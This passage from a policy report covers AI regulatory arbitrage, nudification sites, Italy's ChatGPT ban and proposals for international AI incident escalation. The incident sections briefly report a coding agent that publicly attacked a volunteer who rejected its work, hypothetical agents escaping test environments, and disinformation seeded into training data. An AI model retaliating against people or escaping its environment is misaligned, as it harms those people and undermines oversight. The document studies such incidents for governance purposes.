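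Criminals can choose the model, the host and the country of registration separately, so they can pick the most permissive option for each. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 nudification sites accessible from Britain on 1 April 2026, with images costing as little as $1. Only two sites checked whether users were adults. A fairly small number of connected groups ran many of the sites, using shared hosting and "jurisdictional arrangements" that helped them evade enforcement. Many sites displayed familiar payment logos but routed payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries, avoiding banks' usual checks.

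The countries involved may not have sought this business. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that states with weak rules or little technical capacity can become "inadvertent sources of harm" to others. An operator that registers its company somewhere obscure is also not completely out of reach, because it may still depend on suppliers that a well-equipped government can easily find. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 nudification sites and found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare, both American companies, provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them.

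### When does leaving pay?

A company deciding whether to leave a market can compare what it saves with what it gives up. Leaving pays when

C + P > M + L

where C is the cost of complying with the law, P is the penalties the company would expect to pay if it stayed and tried to comply, M is the cost of moving, and L is the profit lost from the market. The expected penalty is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. The table applies the rule to two invented companies over one year.

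| Millions of dollars | Large laboratory | Small offshore image service |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved (C) | 50 | 2 |
| Expected penalties avoided (P) | 100 (10% chance of 1,000) | 5 (50% chance of 10) |
| Moving cost (M) | 20 | 0.1 |
| Profit lost (L) | 580 | 1 |
| Net gain from leaving | −450 | +5.9 |

The laboratory stays because leaving would save it $150 million but lose it $600 million. If the fine stayed the same, leaving would break even only if the laboratory's chance of having to pay it rose from 10% to 55%. The image service leaves because it would save $7 million and lose only $1.1 million. Its profits in the market would have to be almost seven times as high to make staying worthwhile.

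By the same rule, the laboratory would gain almost nothing for the cost of moving its seat when duties attach to sales. It would keep its customers, so L would be zero, but it would also keep its duties, so C and P would barely change. Training abroad or keeping one model internal can work better, because the laboratory saves something without giving up the market. Large developers are therefore more likely to move a single activity out of a law's reach than to leave.

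Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies because many of its costs do not shrink with the business. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that making some AI systems comply with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, a minor expense for a large laboratory. Purely digital businesses can also move cheaply. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) makes this argument about initial coin offerings, in which companies sell digital tokens to investors. Buyers anywhere could take part, so when the legal risk rose in the United States in 2017, issuers could shift their sales to Europe at little cost. The image service is more like these issuers than like the laboratory.

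Companies can also gain from threatening to leave when they don't intend to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes such arguments, reports that OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. A threat to abandon a large market would not be credible from a company like the invented laboratory, but the company would lose nothing by making it, and lawmakers may believe it. The threat is more plausible from start-ups, which have fewer customers to lose and can choose where to begin.

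The rule leaves out a third option, which is to stay and ignore the law. Suppose the image service has no assets in the country and a 5% chance of having to pay the $10 million fine. The expected fine is then $0.5 million, so the service would still make $0.5 million on average. Leaving would cost it $0.1 million and bring in nothing from that market, while compliance would cost twice its profit. This may be why the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach so many sites from Britain. Raising the fine makes little difference to services like these if nobody can collect it.

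### Where victims can sue

Victims can sometimes choose a jurisdiction too, and their choice can offset a company's. If the app firm leaves country D after the poisonings, the families can still sue over them in C or in the developer's home country, A. A court in A may apply D's law, because many legal systems use the law of the place where the harm occurred. The families would then get A's procedures for obtaining documents, but not necessarily the level of damages usual in A.

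Even a simple case can raise the questions of which country's courts can hear it and which law they would apply. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, though the claim did not go ahead. A case with several companies is harder. In another of Tran's examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

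The choice of court also helps some victims more than others. A family in D would need a lawyer in A and enough money for a long case, perhaps against a company with far greater resources. Tran notes that compensation standards and court capacity differ widely between countries, so families with the same injury may receive very different sums, or nothing.

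## How often does strict regulation push activity elsewhere?

Large AI developers have delayed or withheld a minority of their products in Europe, mostly because of data protection law, but there is little evidence that strict rules have made them relocate. Some harms have clearly continued in other countries after one country acted, though nobody has counted how often. Each of these outcomes needs its own evidence, because withholding a model from France, for example, does not move activity to the United States if the company would have released it there anyway.

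### Products withheld or delayed

The best figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached Britain later than the United States or not at all. That is about 41 releases for the EU and 26 for Britain, so the 68 cases whose causes GovAI investigated seem to include some releases twice.

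GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. In nine others the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The law most often responsible was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), especially its limits on training with personal data. Britain has a broadly similar data protection law but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models.

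These attributions rest on public sources, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators. According to CEPA, an American think tank, many European policymakers believe that US companies slow their launches to make a political point. A company's claim that regulation caused a delay is more credible when a regulator had asked for something specific. In June 2024, for example, Meta delayed upgrades of its Llama models in Europe. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that Meta blamed requests from Ireland's data protection regulator, which hindered training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had the highest rate of delays in GovAI's data, with about 26% of its releases delayed in the EU and 15% in Britain.

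The most notable delay to a European release was only partial. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, but European developers could build on it from the same day as Americans. Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, who wants policymakers to take delays into account when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but some delays are desirable because the law is meant to keep unlawful products off the market until companies fix them.

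GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months covered by the data, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. The figures are therefore good evidence about the effects of data protection law but only weak evidence about AI safety law.

Apple, which was not one of the four companies, is the most prominent recent case. In June 2026 it announced that Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year, although it would come to Macs there. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple argued that the Commission's interpretation of the law would let any rival assistant read users' messages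 and control their apps without essential protections. It had proposed launching Siri AI while phasing in a safer form of access for rivals over 18 months.

The Commission replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that the company had merely asked for an exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The assistant was still unavailable in October. The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought a delay of about five months was the best case and saw the delay as a way to pressure the Commission (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*).

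Both sides may be right, since the law does not ban Siri AI but attaches a condition that Apple does not want to meet. The launch on Macs suggests that the dispute is about rivals' access to the phone, not the assistant's safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay comes from security worries and how much from bargaining.

### Threats to leave California

*State Yields on AI Laws*, a *Los Angeles Times* article (Wong, 2025), reports that California's technology companies told politicians in 2025 that they would leave unless restrictive AI bills were dropped. Governor Gavin Newsom rejected a bill meant to make companion chatbots safer for children, and legislators weakened or abandoned other measures. Activists thought the threats had worked. If so, lawmakers believed the companies, but we can't tell whether the companies would have left, because the stricter rules never took effect.

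SB 53 became law with Anthropic's public support. OpenAI (2025) had urged the state to ensure that companies "adhere to global and federal safety ecosystems", a request for uniform rules. A month after the law took effect, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, published *AI and California's Future* (2026). The report credits SB 53 with giving developers legal clarity but warns of a "high-cost compliance ceiling" while Florida, Arizona and Nevada try to attract AI companies with lighter rules. It also says that California had 43% of all US technology layoffs in 2025, about 73,500 jobs. Those layoffs don't show that companies moved elsewhere, and they happened before SB 53 took effect.

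The number of company headquarters leaving California was small but growing, and the effect on jobs was also small, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's summary (PPIC, 2025) of *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (Bohn, Neumark and colleagues, 2025). The study covered companies in general, not just AI developers. The researchers thought taxes and regulation were a key place to look for ways to keep companies.

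Some prominent recent company moves had nothing to do with AI rules. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, moved numerous companies to Nevada and Florida, including those that manage their yachts, and the investor Peter Thiel moved Thiel Capital to Miami. These are investment and holding companies, not AI laboratories, and Heise's *Strict Laws and Wealth Tax* connects their moves to a proposed wealth tax.

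The only evidence that SB 53 drives developers out of California is threats and forecasts, which do not show that any developer has left because of the law. Less than a year of experience with the law is also too little to rule out later departures. Moving to Texas might not end a company's duty to report, because SB 53 applies to developers based on their computing power, not their location.

### Where sexual-deepfake services operate

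If strict rules push any AI businesses into weakly regulated jurisdictions, they should push nudification services, since the operators are small and have few assets to lose. There is no reliable count of these services by country, partly because the operators hide.

Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) shows how much work it takes to find out who operates a nudification site. The investigators examined a group of sites with names such as Crushmate and CrushAI, which were linked by an identical tag for Google's traffic-measurement service. Almost every site had concealed its registration details, but one record named Joy Timeline, the Hong Kong company that Meta had sued. Joy Timeline had openly registered 158 domains. Besides the one with the Crushmate name, 28 of them had almost the same layout and also appeared to offer nudification.

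A Hong Kong registration does not show that the operators were avoiding stricter laws, because they may live there. Counting sites can also overstate how much activity moves. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found signs that a single entity ran Clothoff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes, including dedicated servers that held a small number of mostly related sites. If that entity moved, a count of sites would show four relocations instead of one.

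Nudification sites often rely on technical suppliers in the United States, where the law on this subject is strict. In May 2025 the country made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Indicator found sites that used Amazon or Cloudflare, and 53 of the 85 it examined let users sign in through Google. These figures don't show where the sites are hosted, because Cloudflare often delivers pages from other companies' servers, which could be anywhere.

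The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) also found that nudification services were advertising openly in Britain while the country was trying to restrict them. Between April and July 2025, operators posted more than 600 identical advertisements to British users of Facebook and Instagram, despite Meta's commitment to stop such promotion. Operators that can reach British customers this easily have little need to look for markets with weaker regulation.

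Removing a tool often fails to end the harm. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025 and observed that new versions quickly replaced tools that had been taken down. But the replacement may be in the same country as the original, and then the problem is weak enforcement, not a gap between jurisdictions. Authorities can also reach some operators. CyberMaterial's *US, France Seize Deepfake Sites, Operators* reports that in 2026, US and French authorities seized two deepfake pornography sites and arrested the alleged operators.

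The best-documented cases of displacement are the geoblocks by X and Undress.cc, but the evidence shows only that the harm could continue abroad. To show that the blocks increased harm abroad, researchers would need each country's usage figures from before and after the blocks, which neither company has published.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Users can also get around a rule without any company moving. The best-measured example is from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. The ban lasted about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) treated it as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, because it came suddenly and affected only one country.

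They followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. The main measure was whether a programmer published a release, a version of a program that is ready for others to install, on a given day. To separate the ban from anything else happening that week, the two economists subtracted the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy:

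effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The "before" period was the last Monday and Tuesday in March, and the "after" period was the Monday and Tuesday of the following week. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the effect was a drop of 1.2 percentage points in the share publishing a release on a given day. That share averaged about 2.4%, so their output on this measure fell by about half.

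The estimate is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to one of about 2.2. Output may therefore have dropped by anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths. Three broader measures of the same programmers' activity showed no significant change, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organisation. The study also tested the next three business days, when the effect was no longer significant.

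The evidence on circumvention is firmer. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google search interest in VPNs in Italy was 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. Ordinary use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, barely changed, but the number of people using Tor bridges, which are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9%.

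Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that Italians lost a couple of days finding a way around the ban and then carried on. This is plausible, but nobody observed programmers using ChatGPT through a VPN, and some may have switched to another tool. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working during the ban. The episode therefore shows the effect of losing one product, not AI in general.

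A later paper, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates a smaller but still noticeable effect, an 8.7% fall in productivity in Italy immediately after the ban. It also found that VPN searches returned to normal once the ban ended, which strengthens the case that the ban had caused them to rise. Such productivity estimates understate the effect of losing access, because some of the people counted as cut off got around the ban and kept using ChatGPT. If a quarter of users had done so and lost no productivity, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 11.6% for the rest.

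For these users, the privacy risk that worried the authority continued inside Italy. But programmers who rely on a tool at work are unusually able and willing to get around a block. Parents who find that a dosage app has stopped working would be more likely to ask a pharmacist than to look for a workaround.

### Factories and ships

Other industries have a much longer record than AI. Economists have spent decades testing whether strict environmental rules drive factories to "pollution havens", countries with weak rules. They have generally found that strict rules make a country less competitive in dirty industries, but they have not found that those industries moved to lax countries in large numbers. *Do Environmental Policies affect Global Value Chains?* (2016), an OECD study, used trade data from the 1990s and 2000s and found that stricter policies had no significant effect on a country's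 overall trade in manufactured goods, though they had some effect on what it specialised in. ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026) reports a similar result for South Asia, where an apparent shift towards dirty exports looked much weaker under more rigorous tests.

Averages like these can hide a large effect in one industry. In *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, Levinson and Taylor think stricter rules probably have some effect. They note that some earlier studies produced odd results, such as larger effects in cleaner industries.

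Car battery recycling is a clear case. In 2009 the United States lowered its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021) found that lead in the air then fell sharply near the affected American plants, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recycling plants increased production. Newborns' health then worsened within two miles of those Mexican plants, compared with areas slightly farther away. NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021) reports that more babies had a low birth weight. Because the study compares neighbouring areas, a general change in Mexican health would not explain the result.

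Two features of this case carry over to AI. Used batteries are easy to send abroad, and data and models are even easier. The American rule also depended on where the recycling took place, and an AI law that depends on where a developer trains its models would similarly encourage developers to move training abroad. AI has no equivalent of Mexico's birth records, though, so a similar shift in harm could go unmeasured.

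Shipping looks very different, because most of the world's merchant fleet is registered away from its owners' countries. A ship is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and "open registries", often called flags of convenience, accept ships from foreign owners. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) gives the capacity of the world fleet as 2.5 billion tons at the start of 2026:

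| Largest registries | Million tons | Largest owners | Million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | Greece | 397 |
| Panama | 350 | China | 377 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | Japan | 243 |

The three registries hold about 45% of the total. According to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, the ten largest open registries together hold 55%. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 of them, or 11%, flew the Greek flag, the newspaper To Vima reported.

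Many ships have changed flags but few factories have moved, probably because moving a factory costs more. A factory owner has to build or buy a plant abroad, while a shipowner can stay in Athens and file paperwork. Nudification services are more like shipowners, since they can register a company anywhere and keep the same customers. A frontier developer could also re-register, but would gain little.

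The shipping figures overstate how much shipping moves to avoid safety rules, because owners also choose flags for lower taxes and cheaper crews. Open registries are also not necessarily lax. Lloyd's List reports that Liberia remained on the top-tier lists that port inspectors compile from ships' safety records, while a "shadow fleet" has been moving to small and often fake registries. The worst AI operators might similarly cluster in a few places without most companies following them.

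### Do strict markets export their rules?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that strict rules often spread instead of driving business away. Bradford calls this the Brussels Effect. It occurs when a large market with a capable regulator sets strict rules, the people those rules protect cannot easily move, and companies find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere than to make a version for each region.

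In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung examined whether the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, would have effects outside the EU. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they offer outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They thought both were likely for parts of the EU's AI regulation.

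Companies' behaviour since then supports the prediction more for documents and testing than for product features. Companies can easily switch a feature off by region, as Apple did with Siri AI and X did with some of Grok's images. Apple even treated iPhones and Macs in Europe differently.

Rules on how developers train and test their models should spread more easily, because training a separate model for Europe would be far more expensive. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*. A company that tests a model to satisfy the Code has little reason to release an untested one in the United States. But many of the signatories had already published their own safety policies, so their signatures do not show that EU law changed their behavior.

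Public documents provide a more direct test. The AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their models' training data, which anyone in the world can read. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checked them in August 2026. If those 59 summaries were all that were due, about a third were missing when enforcement began. Some of the published ones were vague. Google, for instance, published one document for a broad family of models despite significant differences between them, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries. So the law has given people outside the EU some transparency, but less than it was meant to give EU residents.

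GovAI found that 89% of releases reached the EU on time, which is consistent with a Brussels Effect but does not demonstrate one. A company that launches everywhere at once may have changed the model for everyone, adjusted only the European version or found nothing it needed to change. The act's rules for high-risk systems have been postponed, so they do not yet provide evidence either way.

The evidence on governments is also mixed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares US state bills with the AI Act and finds broad agreement but different definitions and scope. It attributes the agreement to governments and companies influencing each other, not to the EU alone. The clearest copying has been between American states, and it did not spread the strictest rule, since New York replaced its wider reporting trigger with California's narrower one.

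## What would a shared international response system contain?

A shared system would need a common way to describe AI incidents, contact points staffed around the clock, rules for deciding which cases concern other countries, and agreement on who may order a company to act. Only the common description exists so far. The rest are proposals, though some are quite detailed. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to an AI incident, and that countries have no standard protocol for reporting one across borders.

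### What already exists

The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which collects news reports about AI harms, and has published a common framework that officials can use to report incidents. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that the monitor, like other public databases, relies on English-language media and cannot detect incidents in real time. The monitor could not have picked up the Medicare breach before the Australian prime minister announced it. The reporting framework does not oblige anyone to report an incident or to act on a report.

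The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links national AI safety institutes and similar bodies. It was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the new name suggests a focus on testing models rather than on emergencies. Most of the institutes lack enforcement powers, and the network does not give them any.

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information with each other about flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the companies carry out and use the agreement. The agreement covers national security and public safety, so it probably leaves out Grok's images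 and the dosage app's mistakes. It also gives governments no right to see what the companies exchange.

None of these arrangements would have warned Australia in August 2026, when OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach but had not told the government. The press knew nothing about it, the institutes presumably had nothing to pass on, and a message to OpenAI's competitors would not have reached Services Australia.

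### Three proposals

The Future Society published *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* on 14 May 2026. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the report sets out six pillars for infrastructure meant to let governments, multilateral bodies and frontier developers detect, prepare for and respond to incidents jointly. The infrastructure would be "internationally-distributed", which suggests linked national parts instead of one world agency. The Future Society also campaigns for common reporting frameworks, secure information sharing, early warning systems and coordinated response mechanisms across borders, according to its outline of its work, *International AI Governance*. The OECD has supplied the reporting framework, but the other items would need staff, money and authority.

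Just Security proposes something narrower and faster, a rapid response network through which governments would exchange data about an incident within 24 to 48 hours. That would greatly improve on the 83 days that passed before OpenAI wrote to Australia, but only if the deadline is counted from an early enough point. If it is counted from when a government learns of an incident, the count would not have started in Australia until OpenAI's email arrived. Two days is also too long for an attack that spreads in hours. And exchanging data would not settle what governments should demand of a company, which was the difficulty in the Grok case.

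The recommendations of the 2025 Athens Roundtable, which The Future Society organised, are the broadest of the three. The 36 experts in its session on incidents did not reach consensus, but the ideas that gathered notable support amount to a fairly complete programme. Most of it is domestic:

- **Reports:** companies would have to report severe incidents and could report near misses voluntarily. Governments would keep national incident databases, as India has announced it will, and health authorities would add AI-related codes to forms they already use.
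- **Records:** companies would register AI systems in high-stakes uses and document models they use only internally, with regulators seeing those documents in confidence.
- **Readiness:** governments would create emergency powers with explicit thresholds for using them, and would test their plans in exercises with companies.

At the international level, the experts wanted secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, guidance on using the OECD's framework, and money for countries that cannot build response capacity alone. They also wanted the network of institutes to help write reporting standards and common protocols for containment and recovery.

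The health codes may be the most useful item on the list for the effort they require. If poison centres in D had a box to tick for "advice from an AI system", officials could find the dosage app's victims by searching existing records. Even a fast international network can share a case only after somebody in a clinic has linked the harm to AI advice.

### Which incidents concern other countries?

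Passing on every report would make the important ones hard to find. Gomez, Ball and colleagues therefore designed a flowchart that takes assessors through eight criteria in sequence and has three outcomes: *escalate*, which mobilises an international response; *alert*, which sends other countries information or offers help; and *discard*, which leaves the case to national authorities.

1. **Cause.** Did an AI system contribute to the incident? Assessors record their confidence in the answer and provisionally keep unclear cases while they look for more evidence.
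2. **Scope.** Does a rule exclude this kind of system? Many laws exclude military AI, but the team recommends no exclusions.
3. **Immediate danger.** Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that they are contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or stop a system? A single yes means escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
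4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a cause with a recent one? If so, assessors add the harms together. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, 60 days for a similar kind of use, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. **Severity.** Does the harm reach Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") in any of ten categories, which range from physical injury to privacy? If so, they escalate.
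6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in two or more countries? If so, they escalate. If it has not, but the harm is still spreading across borders, they escalate when containment requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise send an alert.
7. **Permanent damage.** Has a contained incident done irreversible harm with consequences for other countries? If so, they escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Did people narrowly avoid a Level 4 or 5 harm whose cause may exist in other systems? If so, they send an alert. Everything else they discard.

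The immediate-danger criterion would fill the largest gap in American reporting laws. In the hypothetical theft of model weights, California law required no report because nobody had been hurt, but this flowchart would escalate the case on the day the company discovered the theft.

The rule on spread seems too broad. A chatbot that misquotes train fares to travellers in France and Belgium has done confirmed harm in two countries, so assessors would have to escalate the case. Requiring a severity of at least Level 3 would screen out such cases without losing the serious ones.

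Judging permanent damage takes some arithmetic. The team writes D for the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (none), and estimates the total loss as

I = C × N × D + Cᵣ

where C is the cost per affected person or organisation, N is the number affected, and Cᵣ is the cost of reaching a workable new state. Suppose an AI agent corrupts the records of 1,000 clinics at a cost of $10,000 each, and getting the clinics working again costs another $2 million. If they can recover half of what they lost, D is 0.5 and the loss is $7 million. If they can recover nothing, it is $12 million. Nobody knows the true D on the first day, so assessors decide on the basis of the highest value that the early reports allow. They can lower the estimate later, whereas an early estimate that is too low may cost them the chance to act. The price of this caution is more false alarms.

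### Ten real incidents

The team's ten test cases came out as follows.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Cross-border pattern that includes deaths |
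| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Linked incidents with combined harm of Level 4 or 5 |
| Russian-linked websites seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 harm that is hard to reverse |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss, as researchers found the flaw first |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work | Alert | Little harm so far, but serious if repeated widely |
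| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military systems reportedly used to select targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause it |

One of the discarded cases involved ricin. There was no public evidence that the suspect, a doctor who already knew some toxicology, had used AI. If the suspect's chat history showed that AI had given expert help with making ricin, the immediate-danger criterion would have required escalation at once. The outcome therefore depends on records that the Indian police and OpenAI are unlikely to share. The flowchart's rule is to keep a case while AI's role is unclear, so discarding this one looks premature. The team raises the idea of a "hold for investigation" status.

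The team discarded the Israeli systems because they were military, even though it recommends no such exclusions. The inconsistency matters because the Israeli case would have been the most severe of the ten. Including military incidents in the system would make governments less willing to join, but leaving them out altogether could hide a fault that a military system shares with civilian ones. The team suggests recording such cases and referring them elsewhere, which seems a sensible compromise.

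### Counting Grok's images together

Grok's images show why the criterion on patterns is necessary. An official who assessed a single image of a woman in Jakarta would probably have found moderate harm to one person in one country and discarded the case. At the reported peak of 6,700 images an hour, an official who spent a minute on each image would also have needed about 112 hours to review one hour's output.

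The team treated the images as one incident because the same capability produced them and people used it in the same way on X. None of the immediate dangers applied. The combined harm to rights, privacy and decency scored Level 3, which was too low to escalate on severity, but the case escalated on spread because regulators in at least 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations. The images could not be recalled, which also supported escalation.

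The severity score is not very reliable. Gomez and colleagues rate the combined images at Level 3 in their detailed results but at Level 4 or 5 in another passage. Their scale measures tangible damage better than humiliation or distress. It also does not add up harm across categories or account for whether victims are children, although AI Forensics, a research organisation, found that nearly 10% of the material it recovered depicted minors.

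Escalation would also have come late. The evidence of harm in 12 jurisdictions was that regulators there were already investigating, so they would have learned little from an official notice. An earlier trigger, such as a sudden rise in the number of real people Grok was digitally undressing each hour, would have had to use figures that only xAI had.

### When definitions or data are missing

A trigger can work only if its condition is defined in advance and the person applying it can tell whether it has been met. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, a company must know which laws those are, what infringes each one, and what an infringement would look like in its logs. An engineer on a night shift cannot work this out in an hour. The team recommends agreeing on measurable stand-ins beforehand, and xAI's hourly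 count of undressed people would be one.

Triggers that require confirmed harm also fail, because a developer that notices a danger often cannot see the resulting harm, and the police who find a weapon may not know that a model helped to make it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting should be mandatory, because the companies that see the danger first have the least incentive to report it.

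*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would have companies write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, arguing that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, even without confirmed harm. For example, if a company had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, the first escape would be reportable. However, companies would have a reason to write vague claims, which are hard to weaken, so regulators would have to reject vague cases.

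Some harms continue without a distinct beginning or end, such as the mental health risks that OpenAI found among ChatGPT users. An Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations found severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000, and mild forms in one in 50 to one in 70. People use these models everywhere, so these harms would always meet the criterion on spread, and a permanent emergency would not be useful.

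Banks have the same problem with fraud, which never stops, so they track its normal level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. A shared system could escalate in the same way if, for example, the share of weekly ChatGPT users at risk rose from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% to 0.10%, which would mean more than 200,000 additional people. But OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things in different ways, so nobody can yet set a tolerance that applies to both, and each company in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

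The flowchart also links incidents only if each occurs within a set period of the one before, and it cannot reopen an expired period when new evidence connects older events. Investigators could see the Russian campaign as a whole only by comparing incidents spread over a long time.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose every country has a contact point for AI incidents, staffed at all hours, and a small international secretariat keeps the list of contacts and applies the flowchart. The faulty update to the dosage app went out nine days ago. Response time is measured from when a hospital in D notices something odd.

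| Hour | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospital in D | D's contact point | Three overdoses in a week; two parents have screenshots of the app |
| 3 | D's contact point | Secretariat | Fourteen similar cases in poison-centre records; the app's name and language; medium confidence that AI was a cause; no patients' names |
| 4 | Secretariat | Contact points in A and C | Escalation, with a request to stop the wrong doses at their source |
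| 4 | Secretariat | E and other countries where people speak D's language | Alert: tell pharmacists and parents not to rely on the app for doses |
| 5 | C's contact point | App firm | Switch off dosage answers and keep all logs |
| 7 | App firm | C's contact point | Dosage answers are off in every country |
| 9 | Developer | A's contact point | The errors began with the update; four other medical apps use the same version |
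| 10 | A's contact point | Secretariat, for the countries where those apps operate | Names of the four apps, each sent only to the countries concerned |
| 14 | E's contact point | Secretariat | Two suspected cases in E |
| 24 | App firm | Parents who asked about doses since the update | Warning through the app, with advice to call a doctor |
| 72 | Secretariat | All contact points | Preliminary assessment |

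At hour 4 the secretariat knows of harm in only one country, and no child has died. It escalates because the wrong doses are continuing, people in E use the same app in the same language, and only companies abroad can stop the error at its source. If the app firm and the developer had both been in D, E would have received an alert and nobody would have needed to escalate.

The request goes to both A and C so that if nobody answers in C because it is a public holiday, the developer in A can still restore the previous version of the model. The firm warns the parents itself, so no government has to receive their names. B's data-centre company is not involved, because shutting down its servers would have been a last resort.

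The assessment at hour 72 should state what is still unknown. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that such a document separate observations from competing explanations, give a confidence level for each conclusion, note disagreements, describe possible consequences and state the limits of the evidence. It should also record who made the final decision, on what basis and when. In this case, the assessment might give high confidence that the update caused the errors but low confidence in the estimate of how many children were affected.

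The weak point is hour 0, because the response starts only if a doctor asks about the app, and the first overdose may have happened a week earlier. The secretariat could also take a long time to set up. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) finds from past crises that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Chatham House thinks the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could draft the protocols without waiting for a treaty.

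### Common rules or compatible ones?

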